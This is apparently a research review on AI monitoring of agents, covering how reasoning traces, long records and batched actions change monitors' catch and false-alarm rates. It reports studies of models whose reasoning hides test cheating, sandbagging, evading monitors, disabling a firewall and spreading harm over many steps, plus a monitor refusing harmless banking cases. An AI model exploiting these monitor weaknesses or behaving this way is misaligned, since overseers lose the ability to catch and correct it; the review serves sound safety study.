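Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly twisted them to justify their behaviour. In one case the principles called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the model chose the immediate reward, arguing that it might not need the larger one in a year. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a psychology term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours. A more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (motivated), and its ratings rose as training went on. To check these ratings, one of the researchers rated 50 items from one setting by hand, matching Gemini's rating exactly on 27 and to within a point on 46.

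The monitor was the same Llama model without the extra training. It received the principles, the reasoning and the final answer, and judged whether the answer was in the spirit of the principles. Howe and Carroll then repeated the test without the reasoning. They counted the violations that the monitor flagged when given only the answer but not when also given the reasoning. This count rose over training in all five settings. They report the counts only in a plot, with one run per experiment and no error bars. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the monitor, there were between 0 and 2 such cases among about 60 items throughout training.

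The models broke the principles more often as training went on, so the count of excused violations would have risen even if the monitor had excused the same share throughout. A monitor whose verdicts vary by chance would also excuse a few violations on a second reading. The count leaves out violations that the monitor missed in the answer but caught in the reasoning, and it leaves out all compliant answers. The experiment is good evidence that reasoning can overturn a correct verdict, but it does not establish that the small monitor did worse overall.

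Besides being more capable, Gemini had the advantage of reasoning before it gave a verdict. Howe and Carroll doubt that developers can afford to run such a monitor on everything, and report that monitors at the leading companies are usually much smaller than the models they watch. A cheap monitor could pass cases it is unsure about to a stronger one, but it probably won't pass on a case if the agent's reasoning has already convinced it.

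### Why an honest record can still mislead

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it records how the model actually reached its answer. Howe and Carroll point out that faithful reasoning can also be motivated, meaning that it leans towards whatever the training rewarded. In that case, the monitor reads a bad argument that the model has recorded accurately.

A model that favours an answer from the start will describe it favourably whether or not the answer breaks the principles. Its account is therefore as uninformative as the reassuring text that accompanied both flawed and sound items. A monitor may still treat the account as a second opinion, although it comes from the same model that chose the answer. The reasoning is faithful, so testing it for faithfulness would not expose the problem.

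It is unclear how often this happens outside the experiment. Howe and Carroll find it hard to believe that a developer would train a model entirely on data that conflict with its later instructions, and they did not test smaller proportions of such data, such as 5%. They used one model and questions that it could probably have answered without reasoning. Harder questions might leave less room for self-justification.

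### Sound work rejected as the trace grew

Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse in their study of restaurant recommendations, where the monitors kept catching errors but rejected more and more sound recommendations. Five monitors made 4,560 judgments on 19 tasks, of which 4,551 were usable. For each judgment, the monitor saw either no trace, a concise four-step trace, a detailed trace that went through every requirement, or the detailed trace with an added claim to have rechecked a particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, the added claim was false. The traces came from templates, so every monitor read the same ones. The table combines the five monitors' results from the version of the test in which the reviews did not name the restaurant they described.

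| Trace | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the rechecking claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Across all the data, each step up in the trace shown to the AI monitors multiplied their odds of rejecting sound work by about 1.44. Length alone does not seem to be the reason, since the longest trace led to no more false alarms than the next longest. The monitors' ability to tell sound work from flawed work (sensitivity, d′) showed no steady trend, while their threshold for judging work flawed (criterion, c) shifted towards rejection. When they caught an error, they named the requirement it broke 98% of the time, so their high catch rate was not a by-product of rejecting nearly everything.

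The average hides large differences between monitors. These are false-alarm rates with no trace and with the most elaborate one:

| Monitor | Reviews without restaurant names | Reviews with restaurant names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

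Chen and colleagues treat the two Claude models as robust. This is less certain for reviews without names, because the margins of error on the models' trends include both zero and a rise as steep as Gemma's. The difference between the Claude models and Gemma is clearer when the reviews include names. Both Claude models come from one developer, so it is impossible to tell whether their size, their training or something else protected them.

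Naming the restaurant in each review was a simple fix that cut the odds of a wrong rejection by about two-thirds. Without names, a monitor might not know which restaurant a complaint about prices concerned. About 60% of the false alarms in that condition involved this problem, which disappeared when names were added. But the three susceptible monitors still raised more false alarms when they saw the trace, and many of the remaining ones occurred because a monitor treated a requirement as broken when no review confirmed it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an elaborate trace contains more claims, so a monitor that tries to confirm them all has more chances to fail. This is plausible, but it relies on the monitors' own explanations of their verdicts, which may not be the real reasons.

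An operator could not always have used confidence to filter out the wrong rejections. Qwen3-Next-80B reported an average confidence of 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected sound work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it was wrong, so an operator might have been able to filter out some of its errors.

Among 500 flawed and 500 sound items, showing monitors the detailed trace would cut missed errors from 7 to 0 but raise false alarms from 195 to 300. That is worthwhile only if a missed error is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, or 135 times as bad if only 10% of items are flawed. Both thresholds are uncertain because each trace level had only 285 judgments of flawed items, and the 1.4% miss rate without the trace comes from four misses. With two misses instead of four, the first threshold would double to 30 times.

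The review that exposed the error was always in front of the monitor, so the study does not show whether a trace can distract a monitor from an error it has to search for. The study also could not have shown much benefit from traces, because the monitors caught 99% of errors without them.

### Monitors that flag almost everything

Yang, Wu and colleagues also found that monitors of reasoning were too suspicious in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave six open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with a misleading cue in the prompt, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. A monitor then read the reasoning and the response and looked for misbehaviour such as following the cue. In only 1% to 4% of all cases, depending on the model, the cue changed the answer and the monitor missed it. In 31% to 59% of cases, the monitor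 flagged the model even though it had resisted the cue.

Yang and colleagues calculate both figures by multiplying overall rates, such as the share of responses that were flagged and the share of answers that stayed the same. The figures are rough because this method is accurate only if the monitor flags responses with changed and unchanged answers equally often. They imply that the monitor flagged roughly nine in ten responses, which would make the low number of misses unimpressive.

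Yang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to monitors reacting to particular passages and overlooking the reasoning's conclusion. A model that considers the cue and rejects it has done nothing wrong, but the monitor may flag it just for mentioning the cue. The reasoning would then make the verdict worse, since the final answer alone would look innocent. However, the researchers did not run the monitor without the reasoning, so they cannot show that the reasoning caused the false alarms. Part of the problem is the choice of monitor. On the same kind of material, GPT-4o-mini was the most over-sensitive of the models they tried as monitors, and GPT-5-nano was the least sensitive.

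### Where reasoning helps

The first argument for showing monitors an agent's reasoning is that they cannot learn some things any other way. In December 2025, OpenAI published evaluations that later studies have adopted. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026), these evaluations distinguish verdicts about an outcome, such as whether a program cheats on its tests, from verdicts about the process behind an answer or about what influenced it. A model that deliberately gives wrong answers on a test of dangerous abilities is an example of influence, because the answers are harmless in themselves and the concern is why the model gave them.

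The evaluations measure influence by asking the same question with and without a cue. Suppose an agent gives the cued answer in 80% of attempts with the cue and in 20% without it. Then the cue must account for at least 60 of the 80 percentage points, or 75% of the cued answers. A monitor reads the cued answers and flags the ones it attributes to the cue. If it flags 60% of them, the score is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. Scores above 1 count as 1.

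A monitor that flagged every answer would also score 1. OpenAI's evaluations guard against this by combining the score with the share of innocent cases that the monitor doesn't flag. Bürger and colleagues omit that share because this kind of experiment seldom identifies cases that are certainly innocent. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* also uses the score alone. Its monitors did much worse without the reasoning, partly because the experiment required them to find an explicit statement that the agent had relied on the cue. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found many false alarms, so a measure that ignores false alarms probably overstates how much the reasoning helps monitors.

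In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) conclude from three earlier sets of experiments, including OpenAI's, that access to reasoning often improves monitoring substantially. Their own experiment is informative because it includes false alarms. They started with a model that had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, with reasoning that concealed the cheating. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheats and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the honest solutions, slightly worse than chance. Further training then rewarded reasoning that made the output easier to predict, while limiting how far the model could change what its reasoning meant. The same monitor then caught 37.4% of cheats with 3.9% false alarms, and informedness (the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate) rose from about −0.02 to 0.34. Rewarding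 longer reasoning instead raised the catch rate to only 3.9%, so the gain did not come from extra words.

The training changed both the programs and the reasoning, so the experiment did not test the same items with more and less evidence. But it suggests that a trace's value depends heavily on how the agent learned to write it. A monitor with a 37% detection rate also misses most cheats.

There is less evidence from real use. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident of unsanctioned activity by AI agents that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the activity, but the system was not running at the time.

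### How strong the monitor has to be

Howe and Carroll's results suggest that the findings conflict simply because reasoning fools weak monitors and helps strong ones. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested this directly in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Ten models judged answers to factual and mathematical questions, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning that led to it. In the table, "flagging" means that the judge did not say it was certain the answer was correct. The rates are calculated from the percentages Tu and colleagues report for 500 factual questions. Each arrow runs from the rate for the answer alone to the rate for the answer with reasoning.

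| Who wrote the answers | Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 58% → 33% | 0.35 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 74% → 74% | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 63% → 76% | 0.46 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 76% → 84% | 0.62 → 0.48 |
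| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 83% → 13% | 6% → 3% | 88% → 52% | 0.77 → 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% → 37% | 8% → 22% | 90% → 56% | 0.80 → 0.15 |

The weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted far more wrong answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. Accuracy did rise for two of the three strong judges on Qwen3-8B's answers, but 77% of those answers were wrong, so a judge could become more accurate just by rejecting more of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 44% of the correct answers after reading the reasoning, up from 9%. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same rejection rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a small but real gain in informedness.

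An easy mathematics test shows the opposite illusion, in which a judge seems to improve while catching fewer wrong answers. Qwen3-8B took the test and got 94% of the answers right. When it then judged those answers, reading the reasoning raised its accuracy from 75% to 95%, because it accepted 99% of them. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 60% to about 13%.

The simple explanation fits the last two rows of the table less well. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without help, but accepted most of them after reading its reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that this reasoning looked plausible and well organised even when it was wrong. The effect may therefore depend on how strong the monitor is compared with the model that wrote the reasoning, and not on the monitor's strength alone. That would be a problem for the common arrangement in which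 a small model monitors a larger one.

Letting the judge reason before it answers may also help. Tu and colleagues had their judges answer immediately to save computation, whereas Howe and Carroll's stronger monitor reasoned first and was rarely fooled. A judge with no time to check an argument has to rely on how it reads. Tu and colleagues found signs of this when they added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers were the same. The errors of trusting a plausible argument and distrusting an untidy one are both examples of what Anwar and colleagues call elicitation error in their theoretical paper.

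### Whether the flaw is visible without the reasoning

In the studies by Howe and Carroll, Chen and colleagues, and Tu and colleagues, the monitor had to say whether an answer followed the principles, met the requirements or was correct. It could in principle judge these outcomes without the reasoning. In the looped-model study, the monitor had to judge influence, which is rarely visible in an answer. So the type of verdict explains part of the disagreement.

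That explanation is incomplete. Cheating on a programming test is an outcome, and Bürger and colleagues cite earlier work in which monitors of reasoning caught it very reliably. It seems to matter more whether the monitor could have found the flaw without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues made sure that it could by always including the review that revealed the flaw. Howe and Carroll did so by counting only violations that the monitor had already caught from the answer. Under those conditions, the reasoning can hardly improve the monitor's verdicts but can make them much worse. This is one argument for withholding the reasoning, as Anthropic does from the classifier that checks its coding agent's commands.

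The studies that favour showing monitors the reasoning have the opposite bias, because they tend to use flaws that are hard to see without it, and some do not account for false alarms. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question. It would include visible flaws, hidden flaws and sound work, and have both weak and strong monitors judge every case with and without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues name buried errors as the natural next test.

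Even when reasoning is the monitor's only source, it may not contain what the monitor needs. Some researchers hoped it would on hard problems, because a model that cannot reach the answer without reasoning has to write out its reasoning. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on hard questions those models had answered correctly. It graded whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contained every step needed to reach the answer. All five models scored between 95% and 100% on both.

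But reasoning can contain every step and still leave out an influence. Bürger and colleagues gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing correctly without reasoning. By the same calculation as in the cue example, the patient's sex must have influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses in these cases, and a clinical detail at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. The model may need its reasoning for one part of the task, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer without appearing in the text. A monitor that checks whether the diagnosis is well supported might do fine with such reasoning, but one that checks whether the patient's sex affected the diagnosis would be misled by the omission. The experiment used harmless medical questions as a stand-in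 for misbehaviour, and Bürger and colleagues expect that a plan requiring many steps of its own would be harder to leave out.

### When newer models reveal less

The benefit also depends on the agent, and the reasoning of recent models seems to be less useful to monitors. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a substantial decrease in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning. The model's technical report, quoted in the LessWrong essay *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines this as a decline in the "incriminating information" about misbehaviour that the reasoning contains. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring, and that the model broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Google DeepMind has also called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor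 than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remains readable.

One suspected cause is a looped design, which lets a model do more computation before it writes each word. Press reports attribute such a design to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. The looped-model study found mixed evidence on small open models. When the researchers told one model to hide its reliance on a cue and raised its number of loops from four to eight, its monitorability score on logic questions fell from 78% to 42%. But extra loops made little difference on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models were no harder to monitor overall than ordinary ones of similar size.

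If reasoning becomes less informative, results from 2025 may overstate how much it helps a monitor today. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five indicators, including how much better monitors perform when they read the agent's reasoning than when they see only its actions. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five, but none had published them all. Davies and Bearman let developers choose the method of measurement, so a company could report only the additional misbehaviour its monitor caught and leave out additional false alarms.

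## Experiments that give AI monitors longer records

Even a monitor that never sees an agent's reasoning has to read what the agent did, and that record can be long because agents now work for hours at a time. Developers measure its length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 1,000 tokens make roughly 750 words of ordinary English. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that 18 language models became less reliable at deliberately simple tasks as the input grew, and "context rot" is now a common name for this decline. But one of those tasks was repeating a series of words, which is very different from judging someone's work.

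Records from real use can't show whether length itself makes a verdict worse. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for three AI judges of web-browsing agents. The judges correctly recognised 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. The paper warns that length alone may not be the cause, since long runs can also differ in the task, the number of tool calls and the kind of failure. To isolate the effect of length, an experiment has to lengthen the record without changing the flaw in it.

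### Ordinary work added to coding sessions

In May 2026, a team in the Anthropic Fellows Program, which supports outside researchers, reported testing AI monitors on longer records. Monitors of coding agents often have to read records of more than 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests rarely went beyond 100,000. The team added up to 800,000 tokens of ordinary coding work to records in which an agent harmfully disables a firewall. In a second test, they inserted one plainly harmful command into a real, harmless session. The monitors were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check sessions after they end.

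With 800,000 tokens of harmless work added before the original records, the monitors missed the harmful actions 2 to 30 times as often. The thirtyfold rise may be less serious than it sounds, because it is possible only for a monitor that originally missed at most 3.3% of the actions. A monitor that originally missed 40% could miss them at most 2.5 times as often. The monitors did worst when the harmful action was in the middle. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall record and 100,000 after it, a monitor that answered without reasoning first caught only 5% of cases. Opus 4.6 with reasoning on also got worse, but by much less.

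The team adjusted each monitor's instructions until it wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of harmless records, but did not measure this rate more precisely. The monitors answered only yes or no. If false alarms stayed below 2%, informedness must have fallen almost as far as the catch rate. It is harder to tell whether the monitors lost the ability to distinguish harmful sessions from harmless ones or became less likely to flag any session, harmful or not. They could recognize the inserted commands as harmful when the record stopped immediately afterwards.

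### Reasoning, repeated checks and smaller pieces

The Fellows team tried four remedies, and each helped in some conditions:

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| More reasoning before the verdict | Usually raised the catch rate | Opus 4.6 did not use a larger allowance; GPT-5.4 gained nothing from one on the lengthened firewall records |
| Repeated checks during the session | More frequent checks caught more, because the action was still recent | Still depends on a check soon after the action |
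| A reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions | Obvious inserted commands | Firewall records with 300,000 tokens on both sides |
| Fine-tuning (further training) on sessions with inserted commands | Very similar inserted commands | No statistically significant gain on the lengthened firewall records |

The team also fine-tuned the monitor, GPT-4.1, on artificial logs, such as lists of company spending to check against an approval policy. The monitor then did slightly better on the inserted commands but worse on the firewall records. These training examples were only 65,000 tokens long, so neither attempt shows what training on full-length sessions would do.

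Repeated checks require more reading and create more chances for false alarms, and a catch rate measures neither. Each check rereads the session from the start, so checking an 800,000-token session every 100,000 tokens means reading 3.6 million tokens, 4.5 times as many as a single check at the end. It also creates eight chances for a false alarm. If each check had a 2% false-alarm rate and the errors were independent, about 15% of harmless sessions would trigger at least one. The true figure is probably lower because successive checks read much of the same material, but operators should still measure false alarms per session rather than per check.

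Chunking avoids the rereading by giving the monitor one piece of the record at a time. A project from a 30-hour research sprint tested this on 553 agent records of up to 150,000 tokens, looking for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one could. GPT-4.1 mini scored each record from 0 to 100, once as a whole and once in pieces of 20 messages, where the highest piece score became the record's score. Chunking caught about 93% of the cases of deliberately incomplete work that the whole-record monitor had missed, and about 86% of the missed cases in which the agent pretended to be a weaker model. It raised no false alarms on the 293 harmless records.

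In OpenAI's tests, the same model could retrieve a planted fact from anywhere in a million tokens. It struggled here with records a fraction of that length, which suggests that finding a planted fact is easier than recognising that a stretch of behaviour is suspicious. With or without chunking, the monitor missed all 53 records in which the agent reasoned about the task in ways the task didn't call for, and all 17 in which it gave up early. The project tested one cheap monitor, almost entirely on behaviour the agent had been instructed to show.

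### A longer window with less in it

An overseer that approves actions before they run can review each planned action separately or review several together, which takes fewer calls. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, measured how grouping actions affects the verdict. They took correct plans for two kinds of agent and replaced a single action with a wrong one that the software would still accept. One kind of agent handled orders for an online shop, and the other worked across several apps. In the shop, for example, the agent might exchange an item for a version the customer hadn't asked for.

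Each flawed plan had a sound twin that differed only in one action. The monitor judged the twins in separate calls, seeing the last one, two, three, five or eight actions up to and including the one that differed. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why the twins are needed. In four categories of fault, an AI judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding sound runs equally often because the faults didn't change the reply. When told to check each step, the same model caught every fault in these categories and wrongly flagged none of 100 sound runs.

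Han and colleagues tested six monitors. The table gives catch rate, false-alarm rate and informedness for the main monitor, Llama 3.3 70B, and for Claude Opus 4.8, which did best on single actions.

| Actions reviewed together | Llama, shop | Opus 4.8, shop | Opus 4.8, apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77%, 42%, 0.35 | 99%, 3%, 0.95 | 97%, 31%, 0.66 |
| 2 | 80%, 19%, 0.60 | 100%, 19%, 0.81 | 99%, 62%, 0.38 |
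| 3 | 90%, 55%, 0.35 | 100%, 32%, 0.68 | 98%, 64%, 0.35 |
| 5 | 92%, 81%, 0.11 | 100%, 74%, 0.26 | 99%, 71%, 0.29 |
| 8 | 97%, 94%, 0.03 | 100%, 100%, 0.00 | 98%, 70%, 0.29 |

For all six monitors and both kinds of agent, informedness peaked at one or two actions. Judged by catch rate alone, Llama did best with eight actions, but at that length it rejected 29 of the 31 sound shop plans. Llama did better with two actions than with one because it often flagged nonexistent mismatches when it saw only one.

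Catch rates and false alarms also rise together when a monitor only lowers its threshold for flagging a plan, which an operator could reset. Han and colleagues therefore asked each monitor for the probability of an error and calculated how often a flawed plan scored higher than a sound one, a measure that doesn't depend on any threshold. In the shop, going from two actions to eight lowered this rate from 99% to 79% for Opus 4.8 and from 97% to 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitors had become less able to tell the plans apart. With the apps, only the weakest monitor's rate clearly fell over that range. A shifting threshold may explain more of the decline there, but resetting it for the three openly available monitors recovered only 5% to 50% of the performance they had lost compared with reviewing single actions.

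Part of the explanation is that a monitor reviewing a batch of planned actions cannot see their results. Suppose an agent plans to look up an order and then exchange an item in it. If the monitor approves one action at a time, it can see the order's contents when it judges the exchange. If it reviews both together, neither action has run, so it must judge the exchange without knowing what was in the order. In the experiment, the median shop prompt shrank from 4,927 tokens with a one-action window to 3,264 with an eight-action window, because planned actions without results replaced completed actions with results.

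Han and colleagues then restored the missing results. With eight shop actions, Llama's false alarms fell from 94% to 29% and its catch rate fell from 97% to 78%, so informedness rose from 0.03 to 0.49. Adding a similar amount of meaningless filler instead left false alarms at 97%, so the drop came from the results themselves. Much of the apparent gain in catching errors had come from rejecting nearly everything.

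Missing results are only part of the explanation. Even when the results were included, monitors did better with two actions than with eight. For the app agent, restoring the results removed only 38% of the rise in false alarms, perhaps partly because 44% of them were empty. False alarms also rose on plans in which every order number and other value was already known, even though the monitors had been told that a missing result was not evidence of error. The monitors seem to have become more demanding as the batch grew, whether or not they needed the missing information.

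An operator cannot give a monitor the results of actions that haven't happened yet. Another model's predictions of those results recovered 56% of the benefit of the real ones with five shop actions, but only about 10% with eight, no more than filler did. Allowing Llama to defer a verdict didn't solve the problem either. It deferred on 61% of sound eight-action shop plans, and its informedness on the plans it decided still fell from 0.62 with two actions to 0.18 with eight.

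Extra reasoning helped only with short windows. Qwen3-32B's informedness on single shop actions was 0.73 with reasoning and 0.52 without, but about 0.03 in both cases on windows of eight. Training on longer windows was more promising. A monitor trained on windows of one and two actions still had an informedness of only 0.04 at eight, whereas one trained on every length reached 0.63. The tasks in that test were new to the monitor, but the window lengths were not.

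These false-alarm rates are probably too high for normal use. When Llama judged correct plans that an agent had drafted itself, with all earlier actions already carried out, it wrongly rejected 9% of single actions and 28% of eight-action plans. But a session of eight actions needs eight separate approvals if the monitor reviews them one at a time. Han and colleagues estimate that 68% of sound eight-action sessions would pass all eight reviews, while 72% would pass a single review of the whole batch, which would cost less than a third as much. Informedness per verdict is therefore not enough to choose a window, although the estimate covers only sound sessions and so doesn't count the errors that a batch review might miss.

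### Monitors that grow suspicious of harmless records

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found a third pattern in *Paranoid Monitors*. Their agent had to use a user's emails to work out how much she owed her friends, then pay them. In the harmful version of each record, the agent broke the user's instructions, for instance by paying the wrong person. The researchers lengthened the records to more than 50,000 tokens, largely by adding email and file searches. Seven Claude models rated how suspicious each record was on a scale from 1 to 5.

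In records of more than 30,000 tokens, monitors sometimes rated the harmless versions higher than the harmful ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the two versions' average ratings had almost disappeared by 50,000 tokens. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to overload, in which a monitor loses track of events and defaults to suspicion. Some monitors gave no rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of the cases involving large payments split into smaller ones, apparently because it misread the question as a request to help with money laundering.

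Their remedy was to have one model read the whole record and list the relevant facts in neutral terms, in a ledger that a second model judged without seeing the record. In the longest records, this restored a difference of more than 1.5 points for most kinds of violation and prevented the refusals. It did little for the weakest model on the more complex violations. On split payments, the neutral list sometimes made the pattern look so ordinary that the second model gave it a low rating.

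The evidence for both the problem and the remedy is thin. The experiment used one artificial banking task, with 20 records for each combination of length and position. The comparison was uneven because the model that compiled the ledger had separate instructions for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for anything concerning. Knowing what to look for can make a large difference by itself. When Xu added one sentence asking monitors whether a value was of the right type for its field, their average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% on records of the same length. A fair test of the ledger would also tell the ordinary monitor which kinds of violation to look for.

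Other results make it plausible that condensing a record helps, provided the method keeps the right parts. *TRACE* (2026) describes a monitor that compresses the whole record before deciding which evidence matters. Its safety score fell only from about 79% to 76% as researchers added more than 8,000 words, while a rival system that selected what to keep as it went along fell from about 78% to 55%. Cutting the record is riskier than compressing it. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), the average score of a system that looks for the error responsible for an agent's failure dropped by 21 points when cutting replaced compression. Sun and colleagues' organised sessions kept a link from each unit to its source, which would at least let a monitor check what a summary had left out.

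### Why some monitors miss more and others reject more

The monitors in these experiments handled uncertain cases differently. The Fellows team had tuned their monitors to raise few false alarms and told them which activities were legitimate, so a monitor that overlooked the harmful action would pass the session. Han and colleagues' monitors had to confirm that the customer wanted every irreversible change, and they tended to reject whatever they could not confirm. The banking monitors were told to look for anything a user might find concerning, and each added search was something else they could flag. Chen and colleagues suggested a similar reason for the false alarms that followed a more elaborate reasoning trace.

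The position of the error matters too. Han and colleagues usually put it in the last action, where it was easiest to find, so false alarms had more room to rise than misses did. When they moved it to the fourth of eight shop actions, the catch rate of their smallest monitor, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 100% to 24%. The monitor still rejected every sound plan, so it was missing errors and raising false alarms at the same length. The coding experiment might have shown both problems too if it had measured false alarms closely at each length.

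It seems likely, then, that longer records often make monitors worse at telling flawed work from sound work, and that the instructions and threshold determine which errors result. The studies don't establish this as a general rule. Their records differed greatly in length, and the problem with Han and colleagues' 3,000-token prompts is very unlikely to be the same as the problem with 800,000 tokens of coding.

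Some monitors do not get worse with longer records. Xu gave seven monitors records of 2 to 64 turns, along with a second run of the same request and a rule for comparing the two. Two monitors declined, by up to 39 points, and the other five stayed level or improved. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), one of a monitor's detection scores stayed near its maximum on longer records, and another rose from 40 to 76.5. However, "long" there meant 11 steps or more, and the mix of tasks changed with length.

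A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that extra context corrects some of a model's answers and makes others wrong, and that the affected questions differ between models. To check whether a longer record is safe for a monitor, an operator therefore has to compare the monitor's verdicts with and without it, item by item. A second monitor built on a different model might catch some of what the first misses because of the longer record.

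Newer models have narrowed the gap only in some settings. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged single shop actions far better than the older Llama did, with informedness of 0.95 and 0.86 against 0.35, but both rejected every eight-action plan, sound or flawed. Opus 4.8 did better with the app agent. After Han and colleagues reset its threshold, its informedness was 0.67 on one action and 0.59 on eight, a difference that could be due to chance, while the other monitors they compared in this way lost clearly more. These monitors and the ones in the coding experiment are all older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may not carry over to the latest models.

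### Harm spread over many steps

Short windows and small chunks work when the flaw fits inside one of them. The obvious argument for a long record is that some harm is visible only across several steps, but the experiments on length hardly test this. The Fellows team used only harmful actions confined to a short stretch, and expects that harm spread over a whole session could be even harder to catch.

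Han and colleagues built 100 plans with a two-part error, in which the first part was harmless alone, but the second part turned out to be harmful by itself in every plan. Llama caught all 100 from the last action alone, so seeing the first part could not improve its catch rate, and longer windows only added false alarms. The split payments in the banking study come closer to testing whether a monitor needs earlier evidence, since no single payment reveals the pattern. The ordinary monitor got worse at catching them as the record grew longer, and the ledger helped less reliably than it did with forbidden spending.

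Xu recounts the most relevant result, from Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026), who had agents spread a harmful side task over a series of changes to the same software project. Monitors that received more of the raw history still missed much of the harmful work. A monitor that kept a running list of suspicious links between changes did much better, and adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attempts that escaped notice from 93% to 47%.

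## Experiments that add pictures, sound or demeanour

The records in those experiments were all text. When an agent clicks and types in ordinary programs, its overseer can also see the screen as a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. The accessibility tree is a text description of the buttons, fields and words on the screen, and it exists mainly for software that reads screens aloud to blind users. The two forms overlap heavily, so an overseer given both has much more to read but may not learn much more.

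### Screenshots, text or both

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, compared the text, the picture and both together. Their AI judges could inspect a live copy of the computer after an agent had finished its task. The best choice depended on the program:

| Program | Runs judged | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 42 | Text alone and both together, about equally |
| Word | 24 | Screenshots alone |
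| Excel | 38 | Both together |

Shi and colleagues conclude that mixed input can distract a judge. Only the Word result really supports this, and it comes from 24 runs, so a single changed verdict moves accuracy by about four percentage points. The Excel result makes sense because a crowded spreadsheet is hard to read from a picture. *OpenComputer* (2026) gives this difficulty as a reason to check the spreadsheet file directly, since the file shows which cell holds which value.

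Lù and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts label 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents and used most of them to test AI judges. One judge, GPT-4o mini, read the agent's steps with the final screen shown as text, as a screenshot, in both forms or not at all. With the screenshot but not the text, 64.5% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. Adding the text lowered that to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge.

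That figure leaves out false alarms, which here are successful runs that the judge rejected. The catch rates and informedness below are calculated from the study's results. They assume that a quarter of the runs succeeded, which is close to the average of the success rates the study lists.

| Final screen shown as | Accepted runs that had succeeded | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Informedness |
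|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.7% | 84% | 26% | 0.58 |
| Text | 61.5% | 82% | 14% | 0.68 |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 86% | 22% | 0.64 |
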